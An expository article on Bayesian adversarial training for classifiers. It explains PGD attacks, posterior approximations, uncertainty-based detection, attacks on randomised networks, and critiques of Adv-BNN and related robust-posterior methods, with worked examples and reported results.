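# Bayesian adversarial training and generalisation bounds for classifiers facing adversarial inputs

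## Adversarial inputs, adversarial training and distributions over networks

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, within set limits, so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) mislabels it. In a photograph, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. In malware, it can be unused code that gets the program past a detector and leaves it working. Most research on adversarial inputs concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to labelled examples.

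The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training examples. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) judge in *Attacking Bayes* that, at the usual attack strengths, only results from adversarial training have held up over time. Ordinary adversarial training produces one network with fixed weights, while Bayesian adversarial training produces a probability distribution over networks and classifies an input by averaging the predictions of several networks drawn from it. The motive, given by Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, is that a single set of weights fixes a single boundary between the classes, which a strong enough attack can cross, whereas networks with different weights may not share the same weak spots. Much of the case for the method depends on whether they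 do share them, which is an empirical question.

### The attack and the min-max objective

A network with weights θ takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad this prediction is when the true label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the true class.

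The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. The attack budget ε is the largest size allowed for δ, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number in x, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, test many defences at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is 8 steps out of 256.

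A norm is only a proxy for whether an input still looks the same to a human, and it is an unreliable one for malware. The attacker edits a program file (the problem space), but the classifier receives a vector of numbers computed from that file (the feature space). Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, point out that the map from file to vector is not differentiable, so no gradient leads back to the file, and that the edited program must still run. A small δ in feature space may therefore correspond to no working program.

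Within the budget, the attacker wants the δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size, to x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size. The sign function moves every coordinate by α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the step lands outside the budget, the projection Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. The attacker then computes a new gradient and steps again.

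PGD may not find the worst δ, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will do little better than PGD, though they could not rule out an isolated higher peak.

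Their paper also gives adversarial training its standard form:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation chooses weights that keep the average loss low under this attack, where E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ denotes the average over inputs and labels from the population. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and then performs an ordinary training step on the attacked batch. Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes several times more computation.

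Adversarial training with PGD helps, but the problem is far from solved. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this defence at a budget of 0.031, while in Feng and colleagues' tests an undefended network fell from 93% to about 5% at almost the same budget. If the true inner maximum were small for an input, no allowed attack on that input could do much harm. But PGD may find a point below that maximum, so a low loss under PGD is good evidence of robustness to PGD and similar attacks but doesn't prove robustness to other attacks.

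### From one network to a posterior

Ordinary training settles on one θ. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, often a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then updates the prior on the training data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the training labels, so the posterior favours weights that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. To classify a new input, one averages the class probabilities over the posterior, which gives the predictive distribution:

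p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ)

The sum on the right runs over M networks drawn from the posterior.

The posterior is hard to compute because of p(D), the evidence. The product p(D | θ) · p(θ) is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but p(D) is the integral of that product over every possible setting. Even a toy network with 1,000 weights has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ settings if each weight is tried at just ten values, and the integral has no closed form because the network's output is a non-linear function of its weights. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) add in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the posterior of a modern network has many modes, separate regions of weights that all fit the data well. Any computed posterior of a deep network is therefore an approximation, and these approximations differ a good deal.

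Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions q(θ), typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), the average under q of log q(θ) − log p(θ), which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The evidence drops out, because

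KL(q ‖ posterior) = log p(D) − ( E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior) )

and log p(D) does not depend on q. Maximising the bracket, known as the evidence lower bound, therefore minimises the divergence without anyone computing p(D). The cost is about twice as many parameters, a mean and a spread for every weight, and a q that usually settles around a single mode.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network repeatedly and averages the different predictions. Mathematically, this is variational inference with an unusual q. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the thinned networks are highly correlated, so the method tends to understate uncertainty far from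 the training data.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior by simulating a particle sliding over the surface that the posterior defines and recording its positions. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that methods of this type need only a function proportional to the posterior, so they again don't require p(D). The sampler gives exact draws if it runs for long enough, but this takes a great deal of computation. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised processors, and a single draw could take tens of thousands of passes through the training set. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is so demanding that hardly anyone would deploy it, but it is a useful reference for checking other methods.

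A plain ensemble is a non-Bayesian method that trains several networks, commonly five, from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. Because the runs end in different modes, the ensemble captures variety that single-mode approximations miss. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) attributes this weakness to many of the usual Bayesian methods. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than standard variational inference did. Stein variational gradient descent draws on both ensembling and Bayesian inference, training several networks (particles) with a term that pushes their weights apart.

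None of these comparisons involved an attacker. Izmailov and colleagues also report that their carefully sampled networks did surprisingly badly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, so a more faithful posterior may not be more robust.

### Predictive entropy and mutual information

A set of networks gives an averaged prediction and also shows how much the individual predictions differ, which may help to flag an attacked input. Two common measures are based on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

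Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks:

MI = H( (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ ) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

Suppose two networks give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the same input. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy log 2, or 0.69 nats. Each network alone has entropy −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, about 0.33. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.37. If both networks instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average and the predictive entropy stay the same, but each network alone also has entropy 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. The table adds two invented cases.

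| Network A | Network B | Predictive entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0 |

Average individual entropy is usually taken to reflect ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and mutual information to reflect what the model has not learned (epistemic uncertainty). Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, studied mutual information as a way to detect adversarial inputs, and Doan and colleagues' malware work uses it as the detection score. Their 2022 paper uses the same quantity in training, under the name information gain. A detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold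 lowers the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged, but lets more attacks through.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention. They also report a criticism, illustrated by the (0.6, 0.4) row, that mutual information can be almost zero even when two networks favour different classes, if neither is confident. The (0.99, 0.01) row is the worrying one for security, because if an attack moves every network to the same wrong answer with high confidence, both measures are low and the detector has no sign of the attack.

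### Attacking a network whose weights are random

PGD needs a gradient, but a network that draws new weights for every prediction has no single gradient. An attacker with full access knows the distribution of the weights but not which draw will classify the finished input. Athalye and colleagues class this randomness among the "obfuscated gradients", features of a defence that make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier robust. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on such effects, and they broke six of those completely and one in part.

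The simplest attack draws one set of weights at each PGD step and relies on the noise averaging out over the steps. *Adv-BNN* (2018) used this attack to test its own defence, an adversarially trained network with Gaussian weights. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) instead averaged the gradients of several draws at every step. On the STL-10 image dataset, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035, this lowered the defence's accuracy under attack from 37.6% to 30.3%. An ordinary adversarially trained network scored 30.6%, so the Bayesian network's advantage at that budget had come from a weak attack.

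Averaging of this kind descends from expectation over transformation, a technique that *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make images that fool a classifier from many angles and viewpoints. The attacker samples several transformations at each step and follows the gradient of the expected value. For a Bayesian network, random weights take the place of random viewpoints. That leaves open what exactly one averages, and two versions are in circulation:

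gradient of the averaged prediction's loss: ∇ₓ L( (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(x), y )

average of the separate gradients: (1/M) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( pᵢ(x), y )

Here L takes the class probabilities directly. Feng and colleagues use "expectation over transformation" for the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, while Doan and colleagues (2022) use it for the average of the gradients of the separate predictions' losses. The two are equal when the loss is linear in the predictions, as Däubener and Fischer (2022) observe in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, but cross-entropy is not linear.

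A line of calculus shows what changes. Let pᵢ now stand for the probability that network i gives the true class. The averaged prediction's loss is −log((1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ), and its gradient works out as

Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇ₓ(−log pᵢ), with wᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

This is also an average of the separate gradients, but it weights each network's gradient in proportion to the probability the network still gives the true class. Plain averaging gives every network the weight 1/M, including those the attack has already fooled.

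In a two-class example, three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.02. The average is 0.54, so the classifier is still right, and to change its prediction the attacker needs to lower the probability from one of the two networks at 0.8. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a network's log-odds has size 1 − pᵢ, which is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.98 here. The network that is already wrong therefore contributes 71% of the total slope under plain averaging, but only about 6% under the weighted average. The average loss is also a misleading target. Lowering the fooled network's probability from 0.02 to 0.0001 more than doubles the average loss, from 1.45 to 3.22, but the averaged prediction only falls from 0.54 to 0.53 and the classifier stays right.

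Feng and colleagues therefore advise attacking the loss of the averaged prediction whenever the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. Attacks that average the separate gradients are usually weaker, but not always. When the networks give similar probabilities, the weights wᵢ are nearly equal and the two attack directions are almost the same. Averaged gradients are also easier to estimate. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, show that the gradient of a log averaged prediction is a ratio of two expectations, and that a ratio of two sample averages is a biased estimate of it. They build a more elaborate estimator to remove the bias. The bias may not matter much in practice, since Feng and colleagues drew ten networks per step and found no need for more.

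Random weights do leave the defender something. Däubener and Fischer work out the case of a classifier whose scores are linear in the input. An attack of length ‖δ‖₂ fails exactly when, for every wrong class c,

‖δ‖₂ < (score of y − score of c) / ( ‖gradient of that difference‖₂ · cos a )

where a is the angle between the attack and the most damaging direction for the weights drawn at prediction time. If the angle is 90° or more, no attack along that line reaches class c at all. The attacker computed δ on other draws, so the angle is almost never zero. More draws during the attack shrink it but do not remove it. The protection disappears if the defender reuses a fixed set of networks, as with a plain ensemble, because an attacker with full access can then differentiate the very average that will make the prediction.

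### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Clean risk is a classifier's expected error on unaltered inputs, and adversarial risk is its expected error on attacked ones. The robustness gap is adversarial risk minus clean risk. The generalisation gap is error on unseen data minus error on the training sample, for the same kind of input. Take a classifier with these invented error rates:

| | Training sample | Unseen data | Generalisation gap |
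|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| Attacked inputs | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Robustness gap | 18 points | 42 points | |

Strictly, the robustness gap is the 42 points in the column for unseen data, because risk is defined over the whole population. A theorem that bounds this gap compares the two rows, so it doesn't show whether performance on the training sample carries over to unseen data. A generalisation bound for attacked inputs compares the two columns, and it can hold by a wide margin even when the classifier performs very badly under attack.

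The literature does not always distinguish the robustness gap from the generalisation gap. Doan and colleagues (2022) introduce their theorem with a discussion of generalisation bounds, then state that their training objective lets the adversarial risk approach the "empirical risk", which normally means error on the training sample. Read literally, this compares the 50% and 2% entries in the table, and the 48-point difference combines a robustness gap of 42 points with a generalisation gap of 6. Their argument, however, concerns only the robustness gap, the difference in error between attacked and unaltered inputs.

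A small robustness gap means little without the error rate. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a gap of zero, because no perturbation changes its answer, but on ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time.

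## Treating the attack as a random quantity

Adversarial training fits a network to one perturbation per example, the most damaging that PGD can find. The defender doesn't know which attack will come, so several methods describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution over attacks. Most of them also use a distribution over the network's weights, but it is not obvious in what sense that distribution is a posterior.

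### Sampling attacked data and weights in turn

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, worried that a network fitted to a single worst case inside fixed limits could fail sharply against a stronger attack. They set up a game between a data generator, which turns the training set D into an attacked set D̃, and a learner, which chooses weights θ. Both players draw at random from a distribution:

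attacked data: p(D̃ | θ, D) ∝ exp( L(D̃; θ) − α · c(D̃, D) )

weights: p(θ | D̃) ∝ exp( −L(D̃; θ) ) · p(θ)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", L is the network's total loss on the attacked set, c is a penalty for altering the data and α sets its weight. The generator tends to draw sets that cause a high loss with small changes, and the learner tends to draw weights with a low loss on those sets. There is no hard limit on the size of a perturbation, so a large one is improbable but possible.

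According to *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*, a set of reading notes on the paper, each round first draws an attacked set using the previous round's weights, then draws new weights given that set. This follows the pattern of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution by drawing each part in turn given the other. The cost c is the squared distance between the original and the altered input. Each draw is approximate, made by gradient steps with added noise. The method discards the early rounds and averages the predictions of the networks from the later ones.

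Ye and Zhu reported in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* that their method beat existing adversarial training. The published reviews were less positive. One reviewer saw a slight advantage over the other methods on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and traffic signs. Another saw little difference in two of the plots and slightly worse results at small budgets. A third doubted that anyone could reproduce the results, because several settings seemed to be missing.

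The first reviewer also asked which distribution over weights the algorithm converges to, since the paper never analysed the joint distribution of θ and D̃. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, proved that no such joint distribution exists. Suppose there were one. To agree with the rule for the weights, it would have to take the form

exp( −L(D̃; θ) ) · p(θ) · g(D̃, D)

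where g does not involve θ. For fixed weights, the attacked data would then follow exp(−L) · g. But the generator's rule has exp(+L − αc), so g would have to be proportional to exp(2L − αc), which does involve θ. The only escape is a loss that splits into one term for the weights and another for the data, and no useful classifier has one. Put less formally, the learner's rule makes pairs of weights and data with a low loss probable, the generator's rule makes the same pairs improbable, and one joint distribution can't do both.

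The algorithm may still be useful as a defence, and Arce and colleagues leave its practical value open. But the proof means that the networks it collects are not draws from a posterior in the usual sense, and they may not settle into any fixed distribution. One reviewer considered the Bayesian treatment identical to that of Bayesian GAN, a method that trains a data generator against a detector of fakes. Xi'an, in *Bayesian GANs [#2]*, ran that scheme on the simplest possible example, with one parameter per player, and reported that the chain has no stationary distribution. However, the example used flat priors on both parameters, which make drift more likely than a proper prior and a penalty on perturbations would.

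### Making the attack part of the model

Arce and colleagues derive the training procedure from a single probability model. They describe the attacker by a channel, p(x′ | x, θ), which gives the probability of each attacked version x′ of an input x. The channel may depend on the network's weights θ, because the attacker may know the network. In the simplest case, the channel only adds Gaussian noise. It can also apply a known attack and add noise to the result, choose at random among several attacks, or be a second neural network that learns to generate perturbations.

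To protect the classifier during training, they give every training input xᵢ a latent (unobserved) attacked version x′ᵢ and assume that the label arose from x′ᵢ. Since nobody observes x′ᵢ, the likelihood averages over it:

p(y | x, θ) = ∫ p(y | x′, θ) p(x′ | x, θ) dx′

Multiplying these averaged likelihoods over the training set, and then by the prior, gives what they call the robust posterior. It is intractable, so they fit an approximation q(θ) by variational inference. The evidence lower bound now contains the logarithm of an average, log E[p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ)], which is awkward to estimate from samples. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so swapping the two gives a lower value that is easier to maximise:

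E_q[ Σᵢ E[ log p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Each training step draws weights from q, draws an attack on each example in the batch, computes the usual cross-entropy loss and adjusts q. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the channel always returns the worst perturbation, q shrinks to a single point and the prior is flat.

*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* had already described a similar algorithm in 2021. The algorithm draws attacks from an attacker model at every step and updates several networks on them with noisy gradient steps.

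### One input and three perturbations

A toy example shows how much the choice between the worst case and an average matters. An attacker can alter one input in three ways, all equally likely under the channel, and two candidate networks each classify the result into one of two classes. Network A assigns the true class probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 under the three perturbations, and network B assigns it 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55.

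| | Network A | Network B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 1.20 | 0.60 | B |
| Average loss (the tractable bound) | 0.47 | 0.54 | A |
| Loss of the averaged probability (the exact likelihood) | 0.36 | 0.54 | A |

Classifier B labels the input correctly under all three perturbations, while classifier A fails under the third. A has the lower average loss, however, because its loss is so low under the other two. Choosing A is reasonable if the attacker picks a perturbation at random, but a mistake if the attacker can try all three. Averaging over attacks therefore protects against a determined attacker only if the distribution puts enough weight on the damaging ones.

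The two averages can also disagree. If A's third probability were 0.20, its average loss would rise to 0.61 and B would win on the tractable bound, but A would still lead on the exact likelihood, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.41 against B's 0.54. Averaging probabilities penalises one bad failure less than averaging losses does. Arce and colleagues' estimator for the original bound weights sampled attacks just as the gradient of an averaged prediction weights networks, so the most damaging attacks get the least weight. The tractable bound is cruder, but it may therefore be the better objective for a defender.

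### Protection at prediction time

The alternative is to train on clean data and account for the attack when an input arrives. The label depends on the original input x, but the classifier sees only x′, so it has to infer which originals could have produced x′ and average its predictions over them. Arce and colleagues use the training inputs as the candidate originals and weight each one by the probability that the channel would have turned it into x′. Their "offline" version weights all networks drawn from the posterior equally, while the "online" version gives more weight to networks under which the observed x′ is more probable.

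This method makes a different assumption about where labels come from, and Arce and colleagues prove with a linear example that it generally leads to different predictions from the training-time method. It also requires the channel's probability density, which is unavailable for attacks such as PGD, which are defined only by a procedure. It is also slow: on MNIST, the online version took 2,470 milliseconds per input, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary Bayesian network. The training-time method adds no computation at prediction time, and its slowest variant roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 2.48 to 4.69 milliseconds.

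### Tests on attacks not seen in training

Arce and colleagues tested small Bayesian convolutional networks, with a Gaussian for each weight, on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Unaltered | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87 | 44 | 14 |
| One-step attacks plus noise, half the inputs clean | 96 | 81 | 67 |
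| Mixture of one-step attacks and noise | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| Learned attacker, half the inputs clean | 96 | 81 | 60 |
| Online protection at prediction time | 89 | 83 | 81 |

The mixture trained only on single-step attacks with a budget of 1, so the 50-step attack with a budget of 2 was both stronger and different. The network trained against a learned attacker reached 60% without training on any fixed attack method. Clean inputs were essential, since training against the learned attacker alone lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 59%.

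Arce and colleagues conclude that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against entirely different ones, but every attack they tested followed gradients within an ℓ2 budget. Their comparison with adversarial training is also weak. The baseline used one-step attacks, whereas the standard method uses many steps, and it reached only 44% even against a one-step attack, so it may have been trained badly. The 81% in the last row would be stronger evidence if the attacker's gradient also ran through the step that infers the original input.

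They also tested regression. On wine-quality data, 50-step PGD raised the typical error from 0.75 to 15.19 for the undefended network, but only from 0.79 to 0.90 for the network trained with a learned attacker. On California house prices, training with a learned attacker had almost no benefit. The same attack raised the error from 0.20 to 0.43 for the undefended network and from 0.33 to 0.41 for the learned-attacker network. The mixture did worse than no defence, with an error of 0.52.

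### A random attacker and a single network

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, put a distribution on the attack alone. The defender optimises one set of weights, and the attacker draws a perturbation δ with probability density

π(δ | θ) ∝ exp( γ · L(θ, x + δ, y) ), for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Ding and colleagues call this a Bayesian adversary because it has the form of Bayes' rule, with a uniform prior over the allowed perturbations and exp(γL) in place of a likelihood. γ controls how sharply the attacker focuses on high losses. At γ = 0 every perturbation is equally likely, and as γ grows without limit, they recover the ordinary min-max problem. In the toy case, an attacker with γ = 1 picks the third perturbation against network A 60% of the time. This raises A's expected loss to 0.76, above B's 0.54, so even this mild focus on high losses reverses the ranking by average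 loss.

The defender minimises the expected loss under π. Because π itself changes with the weights, the gradient has two parts:

E[ ∇_θ L ] + γ · Cov( L, ∇_θ L )

The first term is the average gradient over the attacks. The covariance term accounts for how a change in the weights shifts the attacker towards other perturbations. Both terms need samples from π, and drawing fresh ones after each update would take too much computation. The algorithm, Abram, therefore keeps a set of particles and moves them while the network trains. The particles are perturbations, whereas in Stein variational gradient descent they are networks. Each particle climbs the loss with some added noise and reflects off the boundary of the perturbation budget, while the weights descend the gradient estimated from the current particles.

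Ding and colleagues prove two results about an idealised version that runs in continuous time with γ = 1. First, the system approaches a limiting equation over any fixed period as the number of particles N grows. The expected squared error is at most a constant times N^(−2/d), where d is the number of input coordinates and exceeds 4. This result requires only smooth gradients, but the bound shrinks very slowly as N grows. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so halving the bound would take 2³⁹² times as many particles, a factor of about 10¹¹⁸.

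The second result is that solutions of the limiting equation converge exponentially fast to the unique minimiser of the expected loss. This requires much stronger assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex in the weights (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which Ding and colleagues call "not realistic" for deep learning. At the edge of the attack budget, the loss must have zero slope perpendicular to that edge. The weights' gradient must also respond only weakly to changes in the attack distribution, which holds when the budget is small enough. Ding and colleagues verify these conditions for a problem like linear regression, after smoothing the loss near the edge. Even when the conditions hold, the minimiser solves the softened problem at γ = 1 and need not be the best defence against the worst attack.

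On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a version of Abram that spreads the particles over a batch of images scored 11% under PGD, while a network trained with the simpler one-step fast gradient sign method scored 44%. Abram did better against attacks drawn from the Bayesian adversary, by 63% to 56%, but those attacks hardly changed either network's accuracy. The two networks scored 65% and 56% on unaltered images, so Abram's lead mostly reflects its higher clean accuracy.

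### Is the result still a posterior?

Variational inference and sampling are called Bayesian because they approximate the posterior of a stated model. A distribution over networks fitted to attacked inputs approximates something other than that posterior. This objection applies to Adv-BNN as much as to the methods above. It also affects how predictive entropy and mutual information can be interpreted, because their usual meaning assumes that the spread of networks reflects what the data leave uncertain.

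The worst-case loss replaces the likelihood with the lowest probability the attacker can force for the label. In the toy case, this is 0.30 for the true class and 0.10 for the other class under network A. These values sum to 0.40, but a likelihood's probabilities over all possible labels must sum to one. The shortfall also varies between networks, so it can't be ignored as a constant. Network B's values are 0.55 and 0.40, which sum to 0.95. Rescaling each network's values to sum to one would give the true class 0.75 under A and 0.58 under B, which would reverse the order of the two networks.

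One reply is that a posterior doesn't need a likelihood, which is the approach Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) take in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*. The ordinary posterior is the distribution that maximises the evidence lower bound, and generalised Bayesian inference allows any loss to replace −log p(D | θ) in that bound. The distribution that maximises the new bound is proportional to exp(−loss) · prior and is called a Gibbs posterior. Using the worst-case loss gives a well-defined robust posterior, and for linear regression the worst attack has an explicit formula. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that a robust posterior could be defined in other ways. On this view, the robust posterior's difference from the original posterior is not an error, because it is the exact solution to a different problem. The drawback is that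 a general loss has no natural scale. Doubling the loss leaves the best-fitting network unchanged if the prior is flat, but it narrows the posterior, so how much the networks disagree depends partly on the scale the designer chooses.

Arce and colleagues give a more conventional reply with their latent-variable model. Because the attack is part of the model, the averaged likelihood is a real likelihood, and the robust posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior of this larger model, though not of the original one. The assumption that labels arise from attacked inputs is artificial, and Arce and colleagues themselves call the attacked versions "fictitious".

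Their experiments fit this reply less well than their theory does. With no restriction on q, the distribution that maximises the tractable bound is a Gibbs posterior whose loss is the average over attacks, so the training they ran is better classed as generalised Bayesian inference. A second problem is that the channel p(x′ | x, θ) omits y, but an attack that raises the cross-entropy loss needs y, and their learned attacker takes it as an input. The model then generates the label from an attacked input that already depends on the label, so the averaged probabilities again need not sum to one. An attack aimed at the network's own predicted class would avoid this, because that class depends only on x and θ.

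## Adversarial training with a Gaussian distribution over weights

Adv-BNN trains on worst-case attacks, as ordinary adversarial training does, but learns a Gaussian distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. Liu and colleagues posted it as a preprint in 2018 and presented it at ICLR in 2019. Their best-known result was a gain of 14 percentage points over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack later erased a similar gain on STL-10, and nobody appears to have repeated the CIFAR-10 test with that attack.

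### The objective and a training step

Each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, independent of the other weights. The prior gives every weight a mean of zero and the same standard deviation σ₀. Training looks for the means and standard deviations that maximise

Σᵢ min over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of E_q[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ, θ) ] − α · KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the log-probability of the true label, averaged over networks drawn from q, after the attacker has made that average as low as possible. The attacker must choose one perturbation for the whole distribution, which is harder if the networks are vulnerable to different perturbations.

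The KL term keeps q close to the prior. For one weight it equals

log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

The μ² term pulls the mean towards zero, as ordinary weight decay does. The sum of the σ terms is smallest when σ = σ₀, and the logarithm raises the penalty as the distribution narrows. At the CIFAR-10 setting of σ₀ = 0.05, shrinking σ from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 1.8 nats to the penalty for that weight.

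Liu and colleagues found the full penalty too strong for small datasets and large networks, so they multiplied it by a factor α between 0 and 1. They used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and 1/50 on their other two datasets. Setting α to 1/50 is equivalent to counting every training image fifty times, which makes the distribution narrower than a standard Bayesian update would.

Each training step begins with ten steps of PGD on a batch of images, with new weights drawn at each PGD step. The algorithm then draws a fresh set of weights by reparameterisation, computing θ = μ + σz from standard Gaussian noise z. Because all the randomness is in z, the loss is a differentiable function of μ and σ, and backpropagation works as usual. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, then μ has gradient g and σ has gradient g·z. When g·z is positive, the noise has moved the weight in a direction that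 raises the loss on the attacked images, so the update makes σ smaller. The KL term widens the distribution again.

Liu and colleagues report that the method adds little training time. They classify an image by averaging the predictions of 10 to 20 sampled networks.

### The reported gains

Liu and colleagues used VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-143, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 143 classes. They used a smaller network for STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. They trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/256 (0.031) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet-143. They then tested with 20 steps of PGD at a range of budgets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

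| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| | 0.015 | 58.3 | 68.7 |
| | 0.035 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| | 0.07 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
| | 0.035 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| | 0.07 | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| | 0.01 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| | 0.02 | 7.5 | 24.6 |

Random weights without adversarial training gave no protection, so Liu and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to the combination. A small attack raises the loss by roughly ε times the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Adversarial training keeps this gradient small on the training images, but much less so on test images, and they suggested that random weights help keep it small there too. Their evidence was the gain in accuracy itself, so the explanation depends on whether the gain is real.

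They checked whether more PGD steps would make the attack stronger. Increasing the number from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy, but each step used a single draw of the weights.

### Zimmermann's averaged attack

Zimmermann downloaded the published STL-10 model, reproduced its reported accuracy and then attacked it with gradients averaged over several draws of the weights. He used 150 steps, beyond which the attack no longer improved. He also retrained the ordinary network with better settings and trained a second Adv-BNN on the averaged attack. In the table, the first row comes from Liu and colleagues' paper and the rest from Zimmermann's comment. The Bayesian networks are tested with the averaged attack and the ordinary networks with plain PGD, which uses their exact gradient because their weights are not random.

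| Network (STL-10) | Unaltered | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | 63.2 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| Adv-BNN, original | 59.9 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The original Adv-BNN had scored 21.1% under the weaker attack at the larger budget, so averaging removed more than half of its apparent robustness and left it below the retuned ordinary network.

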